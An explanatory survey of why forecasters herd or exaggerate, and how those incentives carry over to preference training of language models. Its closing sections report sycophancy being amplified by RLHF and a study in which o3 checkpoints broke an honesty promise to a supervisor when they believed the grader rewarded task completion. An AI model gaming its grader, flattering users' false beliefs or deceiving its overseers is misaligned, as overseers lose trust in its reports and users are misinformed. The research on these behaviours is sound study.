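A contest can produce exaggeration even when all the forecasters are equally able and know it. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a very large number of forecasters who predict the same figure at the same time. Each has a private signal, and whoever comes closest to the truth wins the whole prize.

A forecaster in this contest cares about two things: how likely growth is to equal a given forecast, and how many rivals would be close to the truth if it did. The chance of winning is proportional to

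$$\frac{\text{probability density of growth at } f}{\text{density of rivals' forecasts at } f \text{ if growth is } f}$$

Honest forecasts crowd together near the common prior because everyone gives it some weight. Moving away from it makes the forecast less likely to be right, but leaves fewer rivals to beat. If all the others were honest, the analyst with a signal of 4 would do best to forecast 4, ignoring the common prior altogether. When the others exaggerate too, the outlying forecasts become more crowded and the advantage shrinks. The forecasts settle at

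$$f_{\text{contest}} = \mu + C(s-\mu), \qquad C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+4\tau\nu}-\tau}{2\nu}$$

The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for the honest forecast. C is always larger than H, the weight on the signal in that formula. In the growth example, C is about 0.62 and H is 0.5, so the analyst forecasts 3.24 instead of 3.0. Growth is about 5% less likely to be near 3.24 than near 3.0, but about 10% fewer rivals would be close to 3.24, so the analyst does better with the higher forecast.

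The exaggeration is proportionally greatest when signals are imprecise. With a signal precision of 0.25, the contest forecast is 2.78 and the honest forecast is 2.40. With a precision of 4, they are 3.66 and 3.60.

Clients lose little from this. Averaged over all possible signals, the contest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the honest forecast and 0.63 for the shaded one. Each signal still leads to a different forecast, so clients who know C can work out the signal and, from it, the honest forecast.

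### Predictions by type of evaluation

The table lists the behavior that each kind of evaluation should lead to. Many real evaluations combine several of these conditions, and their effects can offset one another, as the effects of reputation and a contest do.

| What the evaluator sees and rewards | Other conditions | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast's measured error | None | Honesty (3.0 in the growth example) |
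| Apparent talent, judged after the outcome | Forecaster doesn't know their own ability; evaluator takes forecasts at face value | Shading toward the common prior (2.5) |
| Apparent talent, judged after the outcome | Forecaster doesn't know their own ability; evaluator expects shading | Vague forecasts that show only the direction of the evidence (2.56) |
| Apparent talent, judged after the outcome and beside a colleague's choice | Able people tend to make the same mistakes | Copying the colleague, even against the evidence as a whole |
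| How promising a choice looks before the outcome | Evaluator shares the common prior | Choosing what the common prior favours |
| Closeness to the evaluator's own opinion | Forecaster can find out that opinion | Agreeing with the evaluator, even away from the common prior |
| Apparent reliability, with little chance of a check | Audiences hold different beliefs | Slanting toward each audience's beliefs |
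| Apparent talent, with a check only if people act on the advice | Common prior is against acting | Recommending inaction |
| Apparent talent | People know their own ability | Exaggeration, mostly by the less able |
| Apparent talent over a series of decisions | People know how good their information is | Overreaction at first, then too little change |
| Being the most accurate of many | Winner takes the whole prize | Exaggeration (3.24) |

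## How herding is tested among analysts and forecasters, and what was found

The theories predict anything from timid forecasts to exaggerated ones, depending on who judges the forecaster and how. Economists have tested these predictions on forecasts of company earnings, growth, inflation and exchange rates, and on stock recommendations. In this research, "herding" usually means shading toward the consensus. Shading and exaggeration are both hard to prove, because researchers seldom know what evidence the forecasters had.

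### Why similar forecasts prove little

Forecasts of the same figure usually lie close together, but honest forecasts would too, because they share a common prior.

Suppose many forecasters in the growth example each receive their own signal, as precise as the prior, and growth turns out to be 4%. Their signals average 4%, but each forecaster gives half the weight to the prior of 2%. Their honest forecasts therefore average 3%, and about 98% of them are too low. An outsider would see nearly all the forecasters err in the same direction, although none had seen another's forecast.

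Honest forecasts should also vary less than outcomes, because honest forecasters move away from the prior only as far as their evidence justifies. In the example, growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point around the prior mean, compared with 0.71 for honest forecasts. Even the exaggerated forecasts in the winner-takes-all contest vary less than growth, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Forecasters can therefore miss the biggest booms and slumps without being timid.

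Forecasters who can see one another's work will make more similar forecasts if they use it sensibly. *Balancing Act*, by Peyravan, Rountree and Sivaramakrishnan, studied firms that had borrowed from groups of banks. Some of the analysts covering these firms worked for one of the lenders and probably had better information. After the loan, the other analysts' forecasts moved closer to those of the lenders' analysts and became more accurate.

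In *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, Cohn and Juergens (2014) tried to separate analysts' influence on one another from the effect of shared news. They estimate that when one analyst issues a new earnings forecast, another analyst raises their own by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for every cent the new forecast is above it. More reputable analysts have more influence. However, they found no support for the idea that career concerns drive analysts to herd or to exaggerate.

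### Two tests that use the outcome

A better test compares forecasts with what happened. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) built one in *Who herds?*. Given everything the forecaster knew, including the consensus, an honest forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. If forecasters shade their forecasts toward the consensus, the forecasts above it will be too low more than half the time.

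Let F be the forecast, C the consensus just before it and A the actual outcome. The test statistic is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(F>A \mid F>C) + P(F<A \mid F<C)\right]$$

To test for herding, researchers find the share of forecasts above the consensus that overshot the outcome and the share of forecasts below the consensus that undershot it, then average the two shares. An average of one half indicates no bias, less than half indicates herding, and more than half indicates exaggeration.

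The analyst with a signal of 4 should think growth is equally likely to fall above or below 3. The shaded forecast of 2.5 will be too high 24% of the time, and the contest forecast of 3.24 will be too high 63% of the time.

Zitzewitz (2001), in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, proposed a method that also measures the size of the bias. In its simplest form, it is a regression that relates the outcome's distance from the consensus to the forecast's distance:

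$$A - C = a + b\,(F - C) + \text{error}$$

If forecasts are honest, the slope b is 1, so a forecast one point above the consensus is followed, on average, by an outcome one point above it. A slope above 1 means herding, because outcomes lie further from the consensus than the forecasts do, and a slope below 1 means exaggeration. The table applies both tests to the growth example, averaging over all possible signals and using the prior mean as the consensus.

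| Behaviour | Forecast after a signal of 4 | S | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading, with a market that takes forecasts at face value | 2.50 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Honesty | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Exaggeration in a contest | 3.24 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Vague two-message forecast | 2.56 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that forecasters who reveal only the direction of their evidence pass both tests, even though they are withholding information.

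The S-statistic is robust to shocks that affect every company. Suppose an unexpected tax lowers all earnings, so that 70% of the forecasts above the consensus overshoot. Forecasts below the consensus will then undershoot less often, perhaps 30% of the time, and the average is still one half. General optimism among analysts cancels out in the same way. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) also reports that the statistic tends to understate any real bias, so shocks and optimism rarely make it show a bias that isn't there.

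They also describe two ways the statistic can mislead. Companies may adjust their reported earnings in response to the forecasts, in which case the outcome is no longer an independent check. Analysts may also stay too close to the last reported earnings, and the statistic would then suggest herding when the real fault is a naive forecasting method. Naujoks and colleagues checked their own data for this second problem and did not find it overall.

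### Earnings forecasts

Researchers who applied these tests to forecasts of company earnings mostly found exaggeration. Bernhardt and colleagues studied American analysts' forecasts from 1989 to 2001 and concluded that the analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information rather than herding.

Zitzewitz reached the same conclusion for American analysts between 1993 and 1999. On average, their forecasts were about 2.4 times as far from the consensus as they should have been, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.42. This exaggeration is much larger than in the contest example, where the ratio is 1.24.

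Naujoks and colleagues found that about 60% of German analysts' forecasts between 1994 and 2005 overshot actual earnings in the direction away from the consensus. Analysts did this even for companies on the Neuer Markt, Germany's exchange for young technology firms, during the internet bubble, although many people had blamed herding by analysts for making the bubble worse.

Analysts in the German data exaggerated more when more analysts followed the same company, as one would expect if they were competing to stand out. The exaggeration did not depend on the order in which they published, although later analysts had more forecasts to copy. Analysts who covered more companies or industries leaned more toward herding, perhaps because they had less time to study each one.

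### Evidence of herding

The results differ for stock recommendations. Analysts rate stocks on a scale that usually runs from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and a rating has no single outcome to check it against. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim (2007) therefore looked at how share prices reacted when analysts changed their ratings.

If analysts dislike leaving the herd, they will leave it only when their evidence is strong, so investors who understand this should react more to a rating that moves away from the consensus than to one that moves toward it. If analysts like to stand out, investors should react less to a rating that moves away. If analysts have neither motive, the distance from the consensus shouldn't affect how investors react, because the share price already reflects the other analysts' ratings.

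Jegadeesh and Kim examined 49,255 one-step changes in analysts' ratings from 1993 to 2005. On the day of the change, the share price moved an average of about 2% in the direction of the new rating, plus 0.75 percentage points for each step by which the new rating was further from the consensus than the old one. An upgrade from "hold" to "buy" would therefore raise the price by 1.5 percentage points more if the other analysts said "hold" than if they said "strong buy".

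The effect was much stronger for downgrades, which suggests that analysts are especially reluctant to give bad news alone. It was also stronger at large brokerages, and weaker when the other analysts already disagreed with one another. It persisted when Jegadeesh and Kim left out ratings published around earnings announcements, or within five days of another analyst's change.

Investors seem to have corrected for the herding on the day itself, since the effect was not significantly different six months later. "The market is smart enough not to blindly follow analysts," Jegadeesh said in *Analysts might herd, but don't trample investors* (2011), an article from Emory University's business school.

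A weaker reaction may instead occur because an analyst who moves toward the consensus is catching up with what others already know, so the new rating contains little news. Peyravan et al. found that when analysts followed better-informed colleagues, their forecasts improved but share prices reacted less to them. Excluding rating changes made within five days of another analyst's change removes only the quickest cases of catching up.

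Kim, Kim and Shim (2023), in *Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, also found signs of herding in earnings forecasts, without using outcomes or share prices. They relied on a model that Kim and Shim published in 2019. It predicts that as the number of forecasters grows, their forecasts become less spread out if they want to be close to one another and more spread out if they want to be different. Kim, Kim and Shim compared the spread of forecasts before and after brokerage mergers, which cause some companies to lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects.

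They found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd, especially when few analysts initially covered the company. This may be compatible with the German finding that analysts exaggerate more when many of them follow a company, because a contest matters less when there are few rivals. But they inferred the incentive from a model of how forecasters respond to one another, and did not show that the forecasts were closer to the consensus than the evidence warranted.

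*Analyst herding* (Reveley, Shanaev and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 85,000 forecasts of British share prices made between 2008 and 2019. Its data included only the average forecast for each stock and the number of analysts behind it. Independent errors would increasingly cancel out as the number of analysts grew. Reveley and colleagues inferred from the size of the errors in the average forecasts that analysts herd, mainly on stocks with at least five analysts.

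Their results hold after controlling for optimism and conservatism, and they argue that the herding is genuine. But errors can also fail to cancel out when forecasters are honest. In the growth example, when growth is 4%, the average honest forecast stays near 3% however many forecasters contribute. The British data are therefore better evidence that forecasts converge than that forecasters shade them.

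### Careers

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's model, in which employers judge lone mistakes more harshly than shared ones.

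Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published their forecasts later and revised them more often. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, had been more accurate in the past or worked for a larger employer.

Studies of other professions give similar results. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) found that less experienced managers kept their investments closer to a standard market index. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that economic forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established.

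Most of these studies measure distance from the consensus, which depends on ability as well as incentives. Jegadeesh and Kim make this objection to Chevalier and Ellison's study. Inexperienced managers may stay close to the index because they know less, in which case staying close is the honest choice. Lamont's result is harder to explain this way, because better information should have made the older forecasters more accurate. But Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, points out that Lamont tested only whether behaviour changes over a career, not whether forecasters at any age give too much or too little weight to others' views.

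The pattern changes when researchers try to account for information. Jegadeesh and Kim report that Zitzewitz found more exaggeration among less experienced analysts, as Prendergast and Stole's theory predicts. But Jegadeesh and Kim found no difference in herding between analysts with more than three years' experience and those with less, and experience made no difference in the German data either.

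A beginner's forecast can be close to the consensus and still be exaggerated. In the growth example, a beginner with a signal of 4% and a signal precision of 0.25 should forecast 2.4%, while a veteran with the same signal and a precision of 4 should forecast 3.6%. A beginner who forecasts 2.78%, as in the contest, is closer to the common prior of 2% than the honest veteran is, but further from it than the 2.4% that the beginner's signal justifies.

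The evidence that boldness is riskier for beginners is therefore stronger than the evidence that they respond by shading their forecasts toward the consensus. Employers also reward things other than closeness to the consensus. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious brokerages, and that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to do so. For stocks that the analyst's own firm had helped sell to the public, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more, which gives analysts covering those stocks a reason to depart from the consensus only by being more optimistic.

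### Why the findings conflict

Findings on herding seem to depend as much on the test used as on the forecasters studied. Clements lists 20 studies of economic and business forecasters. Six of the seven published by 2003 reported some form of herding, while all eight published from 2009 to 2013 reported exaggeration. Forecasters may have changed over that time, but the methods also changed, with several of the later studies using the S-statistic.

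Clements's main objection is that random differences between forecasters can look like either herding or exaggeration. These differences can arise because forecasters use different models, hold different views about long-run growth or misjudge how much weight their evidence deserves. Clements counts all of these as noise, meaning any part of a forecast that doesn't make it more accurate.

Suppose the evidence supports a growth forecast of 3% and the consensus is 2%, but a quirk in an honest analyst's model produces 3.4%. A test based on outcomes will tend to show exaggeration, because the forecast is further from the consensus than the evidence warrants. By the next forecast the quirk has probably gone, and the analyst moves back to about 3%. A test based on revisions will then show herding because the forecast has moved toward the consensus, even though the analyst paid no attention to anyone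 else's forecast.

Clements found this contradictory pattern in a long-running quarterly survey of American economic forecasters. The test based on revisions suggested that about 60% of forecasters herded on inflation. The test based on outcomes suggested that about half exaggerated, and the S-statistic was above one half for more than 80%. A further test, which this kind of noise does not distort, found bias in relatively few forecasters. Clements concluded that the survey gave no convincing evidence of herding or exaggeration.

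In the growth example, adding small random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points, to honest forecasts lowers the slope from 1 to 0.81, the same as in the contest. Noise can also hide real shading. If forecasters shade as in the table but make random errors of about 0.35 points, the slope is 1 and S is one half, so they look honest.

For this reason, a finding of herding in a test based on outcomes is generally stronger evidence than a finding of exaggeration, provided the forecasters aren't just slow to update old figures. Noise probably can't explain all the exaggeration, though. To produce the amount Zitzewitz measured, it would have to account for 58% of the variation in analysts' distance from the consensus. Clements also doubts that economic forecasters have much private information, but analysts who specialise in particular companies may well have some. Zitzewitz found that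 the forecasts of the best tenth of analysts contained about six times as much new information as those of the bottom 40%.

The same contradiction appears in a much larger set of currency forecasts. *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, covers forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar from 1995 to 2024, with 40 to 50 forecasters for a typical currency. The test based on revisions indicated herding in 86% of cases with the current consensus, but in only 44% with an earlier one.

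Forecasters may not know the current consensus when they make their forecasts. In that case, the consensus reflects evidence they haven't seen, and their distance from it is partly due to errors in their own evidence. As new information corrects those errors, their forecasts move toward the old consensus even if they aren't copying it. Clements showed that a researcher who wrongly assumes forecasters know the current consensus will find herding where there is none.

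In Allayioti and Garratt's test based on outcomes, 51% of cases showed no bias, and most of the rest showed exaggeration. The S-statistic also indicated exaggeration, particularly in forecasts for several months ahead. Allayioti and Garratt think differences of opinion, noise and overreaction to news explain the results better than herding. The forecasters' poor record supports this view. For every currency, more than nine in ten forecasters did worse than someone who always predicted no change, at horizons of up to six months.

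Even when a test uses an earlier consensus, that consensus contains information forecasters lack if they never learn the true past figures and see only imperfect estimates of them. Clements shows that all of these tests can then indicate herding or exaggeration among forecasters who are honestly reporting their best estimates.

Some of the disagreement may nevertheless reflect real differences in how evaluators judge forecasters. Investors can compare an earnings forecast with the reported figure, often within a year, and rank analysts by accuracy. They can't check a recommendation to buy a stock as clearly. The theories predict less shading when evaluators measure errors directly, and some exaggeration when forecasters compete to be the most accurate. These predictions fit the contrast between earnings forecasts and recommendations, but no study reviewed here has compared the two using the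 same analysts and test.

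## Whether preference feedback creates the same incentives

Like an investor reading a stock recommendation, a rater usually has to judge a language model's answer without knowing whether it is right, and relies partly on what they already believe. In Brandenburger and Polak's model, this is enough to make managers choose what investors expected. Preference training shares some but not all of the conditions behind that result.

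### The two settings compared

| | Forecaster or manager | Language model in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A person with a private signal who wants to seem able | A model with evidence from its training text |
| Who evaluates | Clients, employers or investors | Raters, then usually a reward model fitted to their choices |
| What they judge | The person's ability, inferred from the forecast | The answer itself, usually beside another one |
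| When they judge | After the outcome in some models, before it in others | Soon after the model writes the answer, with or without checking it |
| What follows | Pay, clients or promotion | Answers like the preferred one become more likely |

The largest difference is in what the evaluator judges. Clients use a forecast to judge the forecaster's ability, but a rater doesn't need to think about the model's ability. Preference feedback can still create an incentive to herd if raters find answers more convincing when they match what the raters already believe.

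Economists have begun to connect the two settings. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) apply reputational cheap talk, the kind of model Ottaviani and Sørensen used, to chatbots trained on human comparisons. Cheap talk is communication that carries no direct penalty for the sender and that the receiver cannot directly verify. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the theory to test whether finished models are honest, not to explain how training shaped them. Except where it draws on Hörner and Onuchic's model, the comparison in the table is an inference from the structure of the two settings.

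The comparison also depends on what developers ask raters to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgements to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. A model can shade an answer only if there is some fact that its evidence bears on. If raters have the authority to decide how blunt a chatbot should be, the purpose of the training is to give them what they prefer.

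Raters may have career concerns of their own. According to Coyne, developers can check raters' judgements against their own labels or against one another, and must decide whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected judgements. A rater who wants to keep the job then has a reason to pick the answer others would pick, like the worker in Prendergast's model who tries to match the boss's estimate. The data could therefore favour conventional answers even if no rater personally preferred them.

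### A rater who cannot check the answer

Suppose a rater is 80% sure that the answer to a question is A and not B. The model has evidence that points to the right answer 90% of the time, and at first it reports whichever answer the evidence favours. The rater cannot check the answer but knows how reliable the model is, so they combine its report with their own opinion:

$$P(A \mid \text{report of } A)=\frac{0.8\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1}\approx 0.97$$

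$$P(B \mid \text{report of } B)=\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.1}\approx 0.69$$

If the rater scores each report by how likely it looks to be right, A earns 0.97 and B earns 0.69, whatever the model's evidence was. A model trained to maximise that score always reports A. If the rater's 80% is well founded, the model's accuracy over many such questions falls from 90% to 80%. The rater's scores are still the correct probabilities for a model that reports its evidence honestly.

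Checking outcomes removes the incentive. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Evidence points to | Model reports | Average reward without checks | Average reward with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| A | B | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| B | A | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| B | B | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With checks, the model does best by following its evidence in both cases, and its accuracy returns to 90%. Developers would not have to check every answer. If they checked a random 42% and let the rater score the rest, a model whose evidence pointed to B would get about the same reward from either report, on average. Checking any larger share would give the honest report the higher reward.

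The harm in this example is limited to cases where the rater leans toward an answer but the model's evidence ought to change their mind. A rater with no prior opinion would give both reports 0.9, so the model would gain nothing by favouring A. A rater who was justifiably more than 90% sure of A would also do no harm, because the model's evidence for B would not be strong enough to overturn that opinion.

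Answers that commit to nothing are harder to check. The expert in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), like Camara and Dupuis's adviser, can avoid the test by recommending the safe option. A model that says only that a question is difficult is also hard to mark wrong, so the developer has to choose a reward for such replies. If the developer set it at 0.75, the model would still report A when its evidence pointed to A. But when its evidence pointed to B, the one case in which it had something to tell the rater, it would say only that the question is difficult, because reporting B earns just 0.69 on average.

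### Choosing between two credible answers

A rater who scores answers by their credibility must give A the higher score, but a rater who picks one of two answers can choose either when both look equally credible. Hörner and Onuchic show that how raters choose in such cases can determine whether chatbots pander to them.

In the model, two chatbots answer the same question. One has the source or tool it needs to answer correctly, while the other has to make something up. Each earns a reward only if the rater picks it, and the rater wants to pick the informed chatbot. The rater has a rough idea of the answer and can rule out some claims.

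Suppose growth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 4%, and the rater's estimate may be off by up to one percentage point. The rater rejects any claim more than one point from that estimate, so a truthful answer always passes. A made-up answer of 2% passes half the time, but a made-up answer of 4% passes only a quarter of the time, because fewer of the rater's possible estimates are close to 4%.

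When neither answer has been ruled out, the rater may be unable to tell which chatbot is informed. If the rater tosses a coin, the uninformed chatbot wins 25% of the time by answering 2% and only 12.5% of the time by answering 4%. It therefore does better with a middling figure, which gives it an incentive to move toward the common expectation, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's work.

But the rater could favor the more surprising answer in these cases. To make every invented figure equally rewarding, the rater has to pick a surviving answer of 4% about 83% of the time and a surviving answer of 2% about 42% of the time. The uninformed chatbot then gains nothing by playing safe, and the informed one does best by telling the truth. The rater loses nothing, since they do this only when the two answers are equally credible. They pick the informed chatbot 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove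 that no other rule or form of debate could improve on this.

When Hörner and Onuchic relax their assumptions, some pandering returns, but only by the uninformed chatbot. It invents answers near safe figures if true answers cluster there, or if the rater's knowledge makes claims gradually more or less plausible instead of ruling them in or out. It also guesses more narrowly when it is the more trusted of the two chatbots. If the rater is 60% sure that it is the informed one, it keeps its guesses between about 0.7% and 3.3%, whereas a less trusted chatbot that is guessing uses the whole range. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing this by changing what users know about a system's identity and seeing whether its errors move toward what users already accept.

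This result shows what could happen with the right raters, but nothing in preference training makes raters favour the surprising answer when they are torn. If they favour the familiar one, the incentive to pander is stronger than if they decided by coin toss. The usual training procedure also takes both answers from the same model, which often has the relevant knowledge for both or for neither. In those cases the rater is not choosing between an informed speaker and a bluffer.

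### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons have another effect that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the truth. They record which answer a rater preferred but not by how much.

Suppose every rater would give a safe answer 6 out of 10, while 40% would give a bold answer 10 and the other 60% would give it 4. The bold answer has the higher average, at 6.4, but loses 60% of its comparisons with the safe one. Each comparison records only which answer the rater prefers, so a four-point preference for the bold answer counts the same as a two-point preference for the safe one.

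A reward model fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula has to predict a 40% chance that the bold answer wins. This fixes the gap between the two scores:

$$r_{\text{bold}}-r_{\text{safe}}=\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx -0.41$$

Measuring the trained model π's distance from the starting model in the usual way, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, gives the training objective and its ideal solution:

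$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time. The table shows how often the ideal trained model gives the bold answer, first with the reward fitted to comparisons and then with the raters' average score as the reward.

| Reward | Bold answers when β = 1 | Bold answers when β = 0.1 |
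|---|---|---|
| Fitted to comparisons | 40% | 2% |
| Average score | 60% | 98% |

With a small β, the two rewards lead to nearly opposite models. Majority voting strengthens the effect of comparisons. If three raters vote on each pair, the safe answer wins 65% of comparisons instead of 60%, and the reward gap grows from 0.41 to 0.61.

Comparisons can also favour bold answers. Suppose instead that 60% of raters would give the bold answer 8 and the rest would give it 2. Its average rating is now 5.6, below the safe answer's 6, but it wins 60% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the trained model gives this bold answer 98% of the time. Comparisons favour whatever most raters prefer, even if the rest dislike it intensely. Ottaviani and Sørensen's winner-takes-all contest also ignores margins, since a forecaster who comes a close second earns nothing, and it leads forecasters to exaggerate.

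### How training magnifies a tilt toward agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general account of when preference training makes a behaviour more common. The paper applies it to sycophancy, defined as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Sycophancy in this sense is closer to Prendergast's yes-man than to shading answers toward the common prior, because users with opposite beliefs would receive opposite answers. But the mathematics covers any behaviour that someone can label as present or absent in an answer, including giving the conventional view.

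Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user's false belief. Let $m_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ the average over the answers that correct the user. In the ideal solution,

$$\text{change in the share that agree}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}}+(1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

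Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger of the two. When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When β is small, the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can make the model more sycophantic even if correcting answers score better on average.

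The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model is nearly certain of its answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such certainty practically eliminates the effect, but this depends on how hard the developers optimise. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 2% of the time, and each agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than each correcting one. The share of agreeing answers rises to 3% with β at 1, but to 54% if developers optimise harder by setting β at 0.1.

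Whether the reward favors agreement depends on the average log-odds that an answer agreeing with the user beats one correcting them. The log-odds of winning with probability P are ln[P/(1 − P)], which is also the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores. The average may not be positive even if the agreeing answer wins most comparisons.

Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to nine out of ten correcting answers 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth correcting answer, which is exceptionally clear, 98% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the correcting answers have a slightly higher average reward because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. So although a single rater's vote doesn't show the margin of preference, a near-unanimous vote affects the reward more than a narrow majority does.

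Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might favour agreement. Raters may want the user to receive a supportive reply, even if they know the user's belief is false. Or they may hold the same false belief, like the rater who was 80% sure of A. From the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training should produce more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, but they do not test this.

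They did test how reward affects behaviour. They took factual questions from sets such as TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

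They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The best-of-N result is good evidence that a bias in the reward changes behaviour in the predicted direction. It doesn't show where the bias came from, because they scored answers with finished reward models and did not trace the scores back to particular raters.

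Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of each answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the difference. The resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. However, it keeps whatever sycophancy the starting model had. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief through selective emphasis. A model may also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

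### Where the analogy breaks down

In these calculations, training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a bias in the scores is enough to change the model, even if it has no desire to look clever and no representation of the rater. Economic theories that depend on planning are therefore harder to apply to trained models. A forecaster who knows they are weak may exaggerate to appear strong, but a trained model would do the same only if exaggerated answers had scored well.

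Equilibrium results may not apply to preference training either, because they describe speakers and listeners who have already adjusted fully to each other. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses cheap talk in which the speaker learns by reinforcement and the listener learns faster than the speaker. It proves that learning from reward leads to an informative language when the two have the same interests. Standard cheap-talk games also have equilibria in which the listener ignores every message, so learning can rule out outcomes that equilibrium theory permits.

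Training scores each answer separately, but career incentives change as a person's record grows. In Holmström's model, workers have less reason to impress employers over time, and in Prendergast and Stole's, managers start out bold and end up defending old decisions. Neither pattern has an obvious counterpart in training, because a reward model has no record of the language model's earlier answers to other users and always gives the same score to a given answer to a given prompt.

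Reputation could matter more after release, when users decide whether to rely on a model again. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that receives a payment whenever a user delegates a task to it, whatever the outcome. The user learns about the agent's performance only by delegating, so the agent must weigh immediate payment against its future reputation. This is a career concern in the economists' sense, but it comes from repeated use rather than from raters' comparisons.

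Another difference is that Ottaviani and Sørensen's clients can work out that forecasters shade their forecasts and discount them accordingly, while a fixed reward model cannot. Once the model in the earlier example always reports A, its reports are right only 80% of the time, but a reward model fitted to the rater's original scores would still give them 0.97. The case of the naive client is therefore more relevant to preference training than the case of the sophisticated one.

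Developers can collect new comparisons from the trained model and refit the reward model. This gives raters a chance to notice that the trained model always agrees with them. But raters who never learn the right answers might conclude that it is well informed.

### Evidence that some models anticipate their graders

A model can become conventional without foresight, but some models now reason about how a grader will score them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They point out that a model can consistently earn high rewards without any such beliefs. To distinguish reward-seeking from merely earning high rewards, they changed a model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

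They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a separate set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI model had responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

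The researchers avoided putting the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and respond to that instead. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning with no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

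| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the later version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended largely on believing that honesty would be rewarded.

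Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is better. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, its behaviour changed comparatively little.

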